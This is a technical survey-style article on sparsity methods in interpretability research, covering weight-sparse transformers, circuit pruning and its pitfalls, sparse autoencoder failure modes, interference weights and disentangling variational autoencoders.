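Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. The equal loss matters because a weaker model might have smaller circuits simply by doing less. The figure is less certain as a measure of how tangled dense models are, because it comes from pruning individual neurons and channels, and Arora and colleagues' work on Llama shows how much the size of a dense model's circuit can depend on the units used to count it.

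With the total number of weights fixed, allowing fewer of them to be nonzero made the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. A wider model has more possible positions for its nonzero weights and fewer nonzero weights per neuron. Training for longer lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger.

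Widening also has limits. Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a year later Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge. Sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply matrices in blocks, and a block that is mostly zeros takes as long as a full one. On Nvidia's H100, the hardware units that multiply these blocks perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Training also has to compute a gradient for every weight, including the zeros, to determine which weights should be nonzero.

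Better software could recover some of this loss, but Gao and colleagues conclude that networks with scattered zero weights will probably never approach the efficiency of dense ones. They therefore consider it infeasible to train a leading model this way. Instead, they suggest building sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, to learn which kinds of circuit to look for in larger dense models.

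### Getting sparse parts out of a dense model

To work around the inefficiency of sparse models, Gao and colleagues connected one to an existing dense model with "bridges", small learned maps that translate the activations of one model into those of the other before every attention and MLP block. They trained the sparse model and the bridges together. The objective penalised translation errors. It also penalised differences between the dense model's output and the output of hybrid runs, in which the early layers of one model pass their result through a bridge to the later layers of the other.

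To test the bridges, the researchers gave a dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they found a channel that encodes the type of mark and changed it to the value it would have for a single mark. They translated this change through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark then rose steeply. A similar edit, meant to make the model treat a line ending in "return True" as if it ended in "while True", had a weaker effect. Both tests used four-layer models, and the researchers chose the channels by hand. The tests show that changing an interpretable channel can steer the dense model, though the dense model may still use a different circuit to compute its answer.

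*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a trained model and doesn't pair it with a sparse one. It approximates each weight matrix W by a product AB, where A and B are both sparse. Each coordinate between A and B becomes a new unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. This can reduce the number of connections even when W has no zeros. For example, a four-by-four matrix of ones has 16 nonzero weights, but one unit that adds the four inputs and sends the sum to all four outputs needs only 8. The method chooses A and B to reproduce W's outputs on a sample of the model's activations, with a limit on their total number of nonzero entries.

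The researchers replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the smallest GPT-2 with factorised versions, keeping 26.8 million nonzero weights. The small errors in each layer added up, giving a loss of 3.90. Retraining the nonzero weights, while keeping the rest at zero, reduced the loss to 3.44. A model trained to be sparse from the start, with about the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45. It needed 2.88 billion tokens of text, while the factorised model needed 20.6 million.

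On two of four tasks, the sparse-trained and factorised models needed circuits of similar size. On the other two, removing the sparse-trained model's circuit did little or no damage, whereas removing the factorised model's circuit did have an effect. The sparse-trained model's circuit therefore wasn't necessary for the behaviour. Yan and colleagues also split one matrix exactly into dense factors. Circuits built from those units needed more edges, so the benefit comes from the sparsity of the factors and not just from splitting the matrix. They applied the method to the much larger Qwen3.5-27B, but replaced only one of its matrices.

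The comparison with sparse training used a fairly mild level of sparsity, about 68% zeros, whereas the sparsest models from Gao and colleagues have 99.9%. The sparse-trained model also lacked the original recipe's limit on activations. The results therefore suggest that factorisation takes little compute to produce a moderately sparse model, but they don't show whether it can match the readability of a very sparse one. The retrained network also differs somewhat from GPT-2, so a circuit found in it is not necessarily a circuit in GPT-2.

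### Testing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked whether one short rule could describe when a weight matters, across all kinds of input. They sampled nonzero weights from the MLP blocks of four models: a sparse Python model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture that Drori had trained on simple English stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text.

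For each weight, they set it to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. One rule, for example, is that the current token is "import" or "from". To test a rule, the method removes the weight everywhere and then restores it only at the positions where the rule holds. Let C₀ be the loss of the intact model and Δ the rise in loss when the weight is missing everywhere. With the weight restored only where the rule holds, the loss is C₁. With the weight restored only where the rule does not hold, it is C₂. The two scores are

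recovery = 1 − (C₁ − C₀)/Δ

inverse = 1 − (C₂ − C₀)/Δ

A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.340 to 2.350. If restoring it where the rule holds brings the loss down to 2.341, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else brings the loss down only to 2.348, the inverse is 0.2. The overall score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse, which is 0.8 here. A weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and holds at no more than half of all positions. A rule that picked half the positions at random would score about 0.5.

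The table shows the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed. The "robust" column counts a weight only if its average score over ten fresh samples of text was reliably high enough.

| Model | Same text | New text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

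Most of the dense models' rules fitted only the passages they were drawn from, so without the fresh text these models would look much more interpretable than they are. The two story models make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data, and the sparse one scored 9.6% against 1.5% for the dense one. The test still somewhat favours sparse models. A dense model spreads its computation over so many weights that removing one rarely has a measurable effect, so a low score doesn't rule out a clear explanation in terms of neurons or other larger parts.

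Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the robust test. Some of them may have a role that the rules can't express, since the rules mostly use one token and its neighbours. One weight in a string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the rules could use only the current token, because the same quotation mark can open or close a string. It scored 0.83 when the rules could also use the previous eight tokens. Changing the language model that writes the rules also shifted the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the four models always ranked in the same order.

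Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that passing the test shows when a weight matters but not what it computes. They examined a neuron that responds to numbers and found separate rules for its nine incoming weights, such as one for single digits and others for two-digit and three-digit numbers. These rules are more detailed than the label "responds to numbers", but they don't explain how the rest of the network uses the neuron's output.

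### When pruning finds a circuit the model doesn't use

In February 2026 Drori, then in the Anthropic Fellows Program, repeated the main experiment of Gao and colleagues on the story models. The three tasks were choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, and ending a sentence with a question mark or a full stop. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked readable, so the original findings mostly replicated.

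Drori then checked whether the circuits matched what the models were doing. In one test, the pruning method had to find a circuit that continued a sentence with "is" after a male name and with "when" after a female one, a nonsensical task that nothing in the training data would have taught. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes, which is somewhat reassuring, but 30 is still very few. Choosing which nodes to delete can evidently make a network do a task it wasn't trained to do. A small circuit with a low task loss may therefore be something the search built from the model's parts rather than something the model uses.

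Comparing the pruned and intact models showed more directly that a pruned circuit can leave out an important step in the model's own computation. In the intact model, one attention head attended strongly from the last token to the name. In a pruned circuit for "he" and "she", the same head attended equally to every token, because pruning had removed all the nodes that compute its queries and keys. The circuit still worked because the remaining value nodes were active almost only on names, so averaging over the whole sentence picked up little else.

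Some nodes had different meanings in the pruned and intact models. One node's activation was negative on female names in the pruned model and positive on male names in the intact one. Another node separated questions from statements in the pruned model, but in the intact model its activation at the end of a sentence didn't predict whether the sentence was a question.

The most practical test used new inputs. In a prompt such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the pronoun that follows should match Leo. All the prompts used for pruning had one male and one female name, so matching the first name worked as well as choosing the opposite gender to the second. When both names have the same gender, the two rules give different answers, and the second is always wrong. The intact model was right on 81% of such prompts, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning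 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts, which showed that they had the wrong rule despite their low loss on the original prompts.

Part of the explanation is layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each block and before the final prediction. If the stream in the intact model has a size of 10 before this step, and 2 of that points towards the right answer, the share after rescaling is 0.2. If pruning leaves a few nodes that contribute only 0.3 in that direction, but shrinks the whole stream to a size of 0.5, the share rises to 0.6. The circuit's prediction then looks more certain than the full model's, although the circuit contains only a small part of what produced the model's answer.

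Drori tested this by forcing the pruned model to use the intact model's rescaling factors. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach a given loss. They generalised better to same-gender prompts in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so freezing the factors closes one loophole but not all of them.

Drori's experiments show that extracting circuits with this pruning method can misrepresent sparse models, but not that sparse models are less interpretable than they seem. Gao and colleagues replaced deleted activations with their averages, while Drori mostly used zero, having found that this usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later suspected that averages would have been more faithful but would have required about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task.

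These results weaken the claim of a sixteenfold difference in size more than the explanation of the bracket circuit. The size difference depends entirely on pruning and might not hold under a stricter method. The explanation is better supported because it correctly predicted mistakes that the unpruned model made.

### Removing parts in every combination

The usual test removes everything outside the circuit at once, so the effects of the removed nodes can cancel. Suppose the circuit adds 2 to the score of the right answer, while two nodes outside it add 3 and −3. The full model's score is 2. Removing both outside nodes leaves it at 2, so they look irrelevant and the circuit looks complete. But removing only the first gives −1 and removing only the second gives 5, so both nodes affect the score. With thousands of nodes to choose from, a search for a circuit that passes the test can find sets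 of nodes to leave out whose effects cancel in this way.

A stricter test requires the output to stay the same no matter which of the supposedly irrelevant parts researchers remove. Even 30 parts have more than a billion combinations, so trying them all is impractical. Researchers can instead remove random subsets or use an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the subset whose removal changes the output most.

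In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of sampling to train a decomposition of a small dense language model. They split its weight matrices into about 10,000 active parts, of which about 205 mattered at any one token position. Training favoured parts that could be wholly or partly removed, in any combination, wherever they didn't matter. Without this requirement, they argue, one could invent a separate part for every training example, have each part reproduce the model's answer on that example, and declare all the others irrelevant there. Such a decomposition would match the model perfectly on the training data but explain nothing about how it works.

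Bushnaq and colleagues' own decomposition passed the random test fairly well, with the model's loss rising from 2.71 to 2.84. The adversarial search did more damage, which they measured by KL divergence, a quantity that is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search and 40.2 after 320, when the predictions had little to do with the original ones.

It is unclear how much of this attack a good explanation should survive. An unlimited adversary can add up tiny accidental effects from many unused parts to break an explanation that is right for almost every purpose. One restriction is to make the adversary choose a single pattern of removals for a whole batch of texts, so that it can't exploit the noise in each one. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness only against removals that someone studying or editing the model might make. Drori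 left open whether sparse models still have smaller circuits under a test of this kind.

Causal scrubbing, which Gao and colleagues regard as the eventual standard test, also checks the meaning researchers assign to each node. If a neuron only signals whether a variable holds a string, replacing its activation with the one it has at any other string variable should not hurt performance. The circuits passed this part of the test for some tasks but not all.

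### Checks to ask of any circuit

A report of a circuit should give the circuit's faithfulness and completeness scores and state what replaced the removed activations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that the choice between zeros, averages and activations from other inputs can change which circuit a search returns, so the scores should hold under more than one of these replacements.

 

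Replacing activations with those from another input can miss nodes that the model needs. In the task about sets and strings, Gao and colleagues used pairs of prompts that share a variable name. Swapping activations within a pair never disturbs the nodes that copy the name, so the search leaves them out. Using average activations instead avoids this problem in this task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes this kind of dependence on method.

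The pruning search needs a control, which is to run the same method, with the same amount of tuning, on a nonsense task. This shows how small a circuit the method can build for a behaviour the model doesn't have. If the real circuit is not clearly smaller than that, its size is not evidence for the circuit. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) also treats the level of sparsity as one of the factors that may change what researchers conclude about a circuit.

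Repeating the search shows whether the circuit is the only candidate. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) penalised reusing edges and found two circuits in GPT-2 for working out which of two people receives something. Each circuit had between 1,100 and 1,300 edges and got every example right on its own, but they shared only 96. The researchers conclude that the model contains several mechanisms for the task.

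Their other figures are a reason for some caution about that reading. Removing either circuit cut accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing, even though removing the first leaves more than nine tenths of the second in place, along with the rest of the model. The second circuit can therefore do the task on its own, but the model can't do it once the first circuit is removed. So a circuit that succeeds in isolation doesn't necessarily do the same job inside the working model.

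The test prompts should include cases where rival explanations make different predictions, like the same-gender names in Drori's experiment, and the report should give separate scores for each kind of prompt. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual workflow averages over a whole dataset and returns one circuit, which assumes, without testing, that the model handles every example the same way.

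Plotting each node's activation in the pruned model against its activation in the intact one can also show whether the node's meaning has changed, in which case it can't explain the original computation. The most convincing check is to use the explanation to predict a mistake that the intact model will make on new inputs, as Gao and colleagues did with long nested lists. A correct prediction can't be an artefact of pruning, because the model being tested is intact.

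## Penalising activations instead of weights

A penalty on activations limits how many units are active for each input, while all the weights can stay nonzero. Researchers have applied such penalties to a network's own neurons, to layers of named concepts, and to a second network trained on the activations of an already trained one.

### Making neurons compete

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic tried to get readable neurons by changing the activation function of a language model's MLP blocks. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, used no penalty term, so they had no λ to tune. Their softmax linear unit, or SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax share of the whole layer:

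SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4. SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1. A feature represented by a single neuron keeps nearly all its strength, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons loses three quarters. SoLU therefore favours aligning features with neurons during training.

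With SoLU alone, models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding layer normalisation after SoLU removed this loss of performance in models of up to 50 billion parameters. Some of the researchers then judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model they came from. They spent a minute or two on the text that activated each neuron most, and called the neuron interpretable if one rule covered at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models of 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% without SoLU to about 60% with it. In the 64-layer model, it rose from 33% to 42%, a difference of only about five neurons.

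Layer normalisation also weakened the method. Because it rescales every vector to a standard size, a spread-out feature that SoLU has suppressed can return at full strength when no stronger feature is present. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after normalisation than before. The check was informal and not blinded, but its result fits the loss and recovery of performance. Anyone reading the activations before normalisation could easily miss these features and think they had understood the whole layer.

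Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in their measure of interpretability, because a neuron's strongest activations show little about what it does when it is weakly active. SoLU allows the hidden features to remain in those weak activations.

### Switching off named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first scores an image for named concepts, such as "black wings", and computes the class from a weighted sum of the scores. With hundreds of concepts the sum is hard to read, so designers often add a regulariser that switches off most concepts for each image. Each unit is named before training starts, but the model may use it to represent something other than the named concept.

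In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) tested this on photographs of 200 kinds of bird, for which human annotators had recorded 312 visible attributes. They gave each concept a gate that depends on the image and trained the gates in three ways. The L1 version uses a gate between 0 and 1 with an L1 penalty. The L0 version uses the random gates of Louizos and his co-authors. The Bernoulli version switches each concept on or off at random with a learned probability. After training, they counted a concept as active if its gate passed a threshold, then retrained the classifier on the active concepts.

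The concept scores came either from a predictor trained on the human annotations or from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. In the table, precision is the share of active concepts that the annotators marked as present. Clarity is the harmonic mean of accuracy, precision and the share of inactive concepts, so one low value pulls it down sharply. Each row uses the threshold that gave the highest Clarity.

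| Concept scores | Gates | Accuracy | Active concepts per image | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | L1 | 68.8% | 8 | 17.5% | 0.37 |
| CLIP | L0 | 83.2% | 51 | 15.3% | 0.33 |
| CLIP | Bernoulli | 76.4% | 14 | 18.2% | 0.38 |
| Trained predictor | L1 | 77.3% | 18 | 47.4% | 0.67 |
| Trained predictor | L0 | 80.0% | 49 | 33.9% | 0.56 |
| Trained predictor | Bernoulli | 77.5% | 11 | 53.8% | 0.72 |

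The most accurate model used 51 concepts per bird, but only about 15% of them were right, nearly the lowest precision among the models. Choosing attributes at random would give a precision of about 10%, based on Panousis and Marcos's two example birds, which have 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes. The researchers call this a trade-off between flexibility and interpretability. A flexible model can raise its accuracy by activating "red bill" for a bird without one, if that helps to separate two species. The Bernoulli model with the trained predictor was about six percentage points less accurate, but more than half of its 11 concepts were right.

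The ranking of the three kinds of gate is less certain. In the L0 rows, far more concepts stay active, which may explain their higher accuracy and lower precision. At equal sparsity, all three gates had similar accuracy, and Bernoulli had slightly higher precision. On a second dataset, of scenes, L1 had higher Clarity than Bernoulli when the concept scores came from CLIP. The source of the scores mattered more than the kind of gate. On the bird images, precision was two to three times as high with the trained predictor as with CLIP for every kind of gate.

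Fifty people also looked at lists of active concepts and judged whether the model had classified each image correctly. Their average trust in a model, which measures only plausibility, correlated at 0.97 with its Clarity and at 0.94 with precision alone.

### Fitting a sparse autoencoder to a finished network

Changing the activation function or adding a concept layer requires training, which is often impractical for a large model that already exists. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) leaves the model alone. It takes the activation vector h from one place in the model, turns it into a much longer vector z, and reconstructs h from z:

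z = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ|zᵢ|. The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is an L1 penalty on the entries of z. Each column of D is a direction in the model's activation space, and researchers hope that each column, with its entry in z, corresponds to one feature of the model. They usually fix the columns at length 1, because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty just by shrinking z and enlarging D to compensate, as ReLU networks can do with their weights.

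The penalty regularises the SAE and leaves the weights of the model under study unchanged, so the model's representations are as entangled as before. The SAE is a hypothesis about how to describe the model. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that only the reconstruction term is directly tied to the model's behaviour.

Even that connection is weak, because good reconstruction favours directions in which activations vary a lot, whether or not the model uses them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an SAE that devoted 593 features to the direction with the largest variance. Replacing the values along this direction with values from other inputs had no effect on the model at tokens after the first. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output devoted two features to the same direction.

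An L1 penalty on activations also shrinks the ones it doesn't set to zero, just as it does with weights. Two common alternatives avoid this. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries of z, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and leaves values above it unchanged. Barez and colleagues caution that better reconstruction at a given sparsity doesn't reliably make an SAE more useful for other tasks.

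### How sparse autoencoders fail

Some SAE features never or almost never activate. According to Barez and colleagues, these dead features can make up 10–50% of a poorly tuned SAE. They are easy to find by counting activations. Engineers can reduce their number by restarting them on badly reconstructed examples or by raising the penalty gradually. Duplicated features, whose columns in D point in nearly the same direction, are also easy to find.

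Splitting and absorption are harder to notice because each feature can look sensible on its own. In splitting, a feature for punctuation marks might break up into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. In absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific one activates instead. For example, a feature for "starts with S" may not activate on the word "short", which has a feature of its own.

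The penalty encourages absorption. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "the word short" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and its activation at "short" is their sum. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs two activations of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the "short" feature points along the sum instead, a single activation of 1.41 reconstructs the same vector, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Limiting the number of active features has the same effect, because one active feature replaces two. A detector based on the "starts with S" feature will then miss "short".

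*Tree SAE* (2026) describes the usual test, in which researchers train a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's activations) to detect a word's first letter. They then select the SAE features that best detect the same letter and count the cases those features miss. *C²R* (2026) attributes both splitting and absorption to penalties that treat each input separately. It adds a term computed over a whole batch, which makes the choice of features more consistent and reduces both problems.

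Good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features. Researchers can check the features on artificial data, where they know the true ones. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), none of 200 SAEs recovered all the true features, although their reconstructions were nearly perfect. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) found that three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

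Korznikov and colleagues also used real activations to compare fully trained SAEs with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns they had constrained to random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for causal editing, while the fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. These results discredit the tests more than the SAEs. Shi and colleagues cite a stricter test, which edits a specific circuit through a few features. On that test, an SAE with directions frozen at their random starting values did markedly worse than a trained one.

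Retraining an SAE from a different random start gives partly different features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They counted two features as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The table compares TopK SAEs with two other designs at similar sparsity.

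| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The L1 version, now used mainly as a baseline, was the most reproducible but reconstructed the activations least accurately. More training helped the TopK version only up to a point, and about 8% of its features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a training change that makes features more stable across random starts in Google's Gemma 2 2B.

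Removing the unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Taken together, though, each run's unstable features covered much the same region of activation space as those from other runs, like different axes for the same plane, so they weren't just noise. A claim about that region may therefore hold in another run even when a claim about one of its features doesn't.

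Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatically written explanations of the features could still score well, but few features reappeared across training runs. Retraining SAEs can therefore reveal a failure that explanation scores miss. It can't replace ablating features in the original model, since a feature can be reproducible without affecting the model's output.

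### Readable features, unreadable connections

Even if an SAE or a similar method found the right features, we would still need to know how they affect one another to understand the computation, and the weights between them can be misleading. In a transformer, features affect one another through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features. The direct effect of one feature on another, called a virtual weight, depends on how closely the direction the first writes to matches the direction the second reads from.

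If feature A writes along (1, 0) and feature B reads along (0.6, 0.8), the virtual weight from A to B is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. This connection may serve no purpose and exist only because two dimensions can't hold many directions without overlap. Virtual weights that arise from this overlap and are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour are called interference weights.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found examples in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP block with a transcoder, which is like an SAE but predicts the block's output from its input. They wrote out every virtual weight between the model's tokens, positions, features and predictions, about 331 million.

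The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". But on the direct path from the current token to the prediction, the largest virtual weight from "IN" increases the score for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens, so an imperfect transcoder can't be the cause.

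To identify such weights, the researchers measured how much removing each one would change the model's predictions (its effectiveness) and raise the loss (its helpfulness). The "utions" weight was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights by effectiveness moved "E" up to second place. Size isn't always misleading, since the largest weights from a feature for Chinese text pointed to pieces of Chinese characters and were helpful.

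Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07 and still left about 50 million weights for a one-layer model. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights were helpful on average, so a better way of ranking them probably wouldn't make the model much sparser. More weights could be removed if some loss is acceptable, since about 2.4% of them accounted for 90% of the total helpfulness. But even that is about 8 million weights, more than the original model has. Turner and colleagues conclude that further progress probably requires a better set of units, not just better pruning.

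### Which kind of sparsity to use

Sparse activations are better than sparse weights for finding which concepts a model represents on a given input. In a trained model, an SAE is a practical way to look for concepts that nobody has listed in advance. Barez and colleagues report that if the concept is already known and has labelled examples, a simple probe often detects it better than an SAE. A concept layer suits a classifier whose decisions must each come with a short list of named reasons, if there are annotations for training and checking the concepts.

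Sparse weights are the better choice for studying how a model computes its answer when researchers can train a small model for the purpose, because a connection that is exactly zero can't carry interference. However, weight-sparse training needs more computation, whereas SoLU with layer normalisation slowed training by less than 1%.

Researchers can also constrain both weights and activations, as Gao and colleagues did by limiting the activations in their weight-sparse models. For existing models, Turner and colleagues point to transcoders that mask most virtual weights during training, so that each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. Barez and colleagues describe work that fine-tunes a language model together with its SAE while keeping the feature directions close to perpendicular. This makes the features easier to recover reliably, but they describe the fine-tuned model rather than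 the original.

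## Training an autoencoder to separate factors of variation

Disentangling methods use a shorter code than sparse autoencoders, often about ten latent variables, and try to make each variable track a single factor of variation, such as an object's position, size or colour. A person could then read the code as a list of an image's properties and change one property by changing one number. These methods usually start from the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in 2013. Its training objective already contains a regulariser, which most disentangling methods reweight or add to.

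### The two terms of the objective

In an ordinary autoencoder, an encoder turns the input x into a single code z, and a decoder reconstructs x from z. The encoder of a VAE instead produces a mean μ and a variance σ² for each latent variable. Training draws the code at random from Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with these means and variances, and minimises

reconstruction error + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

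where q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution for the input x. The prior, p(z), is a fixed distribution in which the latent variables are independent and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The KL divergence grows as the encoder's distribution moves away from the prior.

For one latent variable with mean μ and variance σ², the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). If the encoder gives every input a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the divergence is zero, but the latent variable is pure noise and carries no information. If one input gets a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.1, the decoder can distinguish it from most other inputs, but the divergence is 1.83. Good reconstruction requires codes that are far apart relative to their noise, which raises the divergence.

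The beta-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017, multiplies the divergence by a penalty strength β, usually above 1. In experiments on images, a higher β often gave latent variables that each controlled one visible property. The objective has no term for factors of variation, so it isn't obvious from the objective why this happens.

### Splitting the divergence into three parts

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, looked for the reason by splitting the divergence. Let q(z) be the distribution of codes pooled over the whole dataset, and q(zⱼ) the pooled distribution of the latent variable zⱼ alone. Because the prior treats the latent variables as independent, we can write

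ln [q(z|x) / p(z)] = ln [q(z|x) / q(z)] + ln [q(z) / Πⱼ q(zⱼ)] + Σⱼ ln [q(zⱼ) / p(zⱼ)]

The added quantities cancel, so this is exact. Averaging over the data and the codes gives

average divergence = information + total correlation + mismatch

The information term is the mutual information between the input and its code. It is high when the code identifies the input precisely and zero when all inputs have the same distribution of codes.

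Total correlation measures how far the latent variables are from being independent. It captures every kind of dependence, not only linear correlation. For Gaussian variables it has a simple formula, which *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) gives for any number of variables. For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, it is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), which is 0 when ρ is 0 and 0.51 when ρ is 0.8.

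The mismatch term compares each latent variable's pooled distribution with its prior. A Gaussian latent variable with a pooled variance of 4 instead of 1 adds 0.81 to the term. This term mainly sets the scale of the code.

Chen and colleagues attributed the beta-VAE's success to its penalty on total correlation. If the true factors are independent, a code that gives each factor its own latent variable has zero total correlation, while many codes that mix the factors have some. But the beta-VAE also multiplies the information term by β, which penalises accurate descriptions of the input.

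### What each method penalises

The table shows the weight that each method gives to the parts of the divergence.

| Method | Information | Total correlation | Mismatch | Added penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Beta-VAE | β | β | β | none |
| FactorVAE | 1 | 1 + γ | 1 | none |
| Beta-TCVAE | 1 | β | 1 | none |
| DIP-VAE | 1 | 1 | 1 | covariance of the code |

Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE (*Disentangling by Factorising*, 2018) and Chen and colleagues' beta-TCVAE have the same objective when γ = β − 1, as *Variational Mutual Information Maximization Framework for VAE Latent Codes* (2020) points out. They differ in how they estimate total correlation, which is hard to compute because q(z) depends on the whole dataset.

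FactorVAE shuffles each latent variable separately across a batch of codes, which removes any dependence between the variables. It trains a second network, a discriminator, to tell the shuffled codes from the real ones, and estimates the total correlation from the discriminator's output. The beta-TCVAE estimates q(z) from the codes in the current batch, weighted to allow for the size of the dataset. This needs no second network, but the estimate is biased. FactorVAE's discriminator tends to underestimate total correlation, so Chen and colleagues tried penalty strengths of up to 80 for FactorVAE and trained it for twice as long.

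DIP-VAE penalises the covariance matrix of the code for differing from the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

λ₁ Σ (covariance of zᵢ and zⱼ)² + λ₂ Σ (variance of zᵢ − 1)²

The first sum runs over all pairs of different latent variables. DIP-VAE-I applies the penalty to the encoder's means, which people usually use as the representation, and DIP-VAE-II applies it to the noisy codes. Covariances are easy to compute but miss some kinds of dependence. If z₁ is a standard Gaussian and z₂ = z₁² − 1, their covariance is zero even though z₁ determines z₂.

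The beta-VAE reduces reconstruction accuracy most directly, because a higher β penalises every bit of information in the code more heavily. The other three methods keep the weight on information at 1, so they lose accuracy only when removing dependence between latent variables interferes with describing the data. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the beta-TCVAE modelled the data better than the beta-VAE as β rose, and scored higher for disentanglement. On images of chairs, both methods found latent variables for viewing angle, size, leg style and backrest. Only the beta-TCVAE also found the chair's material and the rotation of swivel legs, which are subtle properties that a code with little information is likely to omit.

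It is less clear whether penalising information helps or hurts disentanglement itself. Kim and Mnih thought the penalty might be unnecessary and undesirable, partly because another method, InfoGAN, disentangles by increasing the information in part of the code. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty, their results barely changed. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) still calls the penalty's role controversial.

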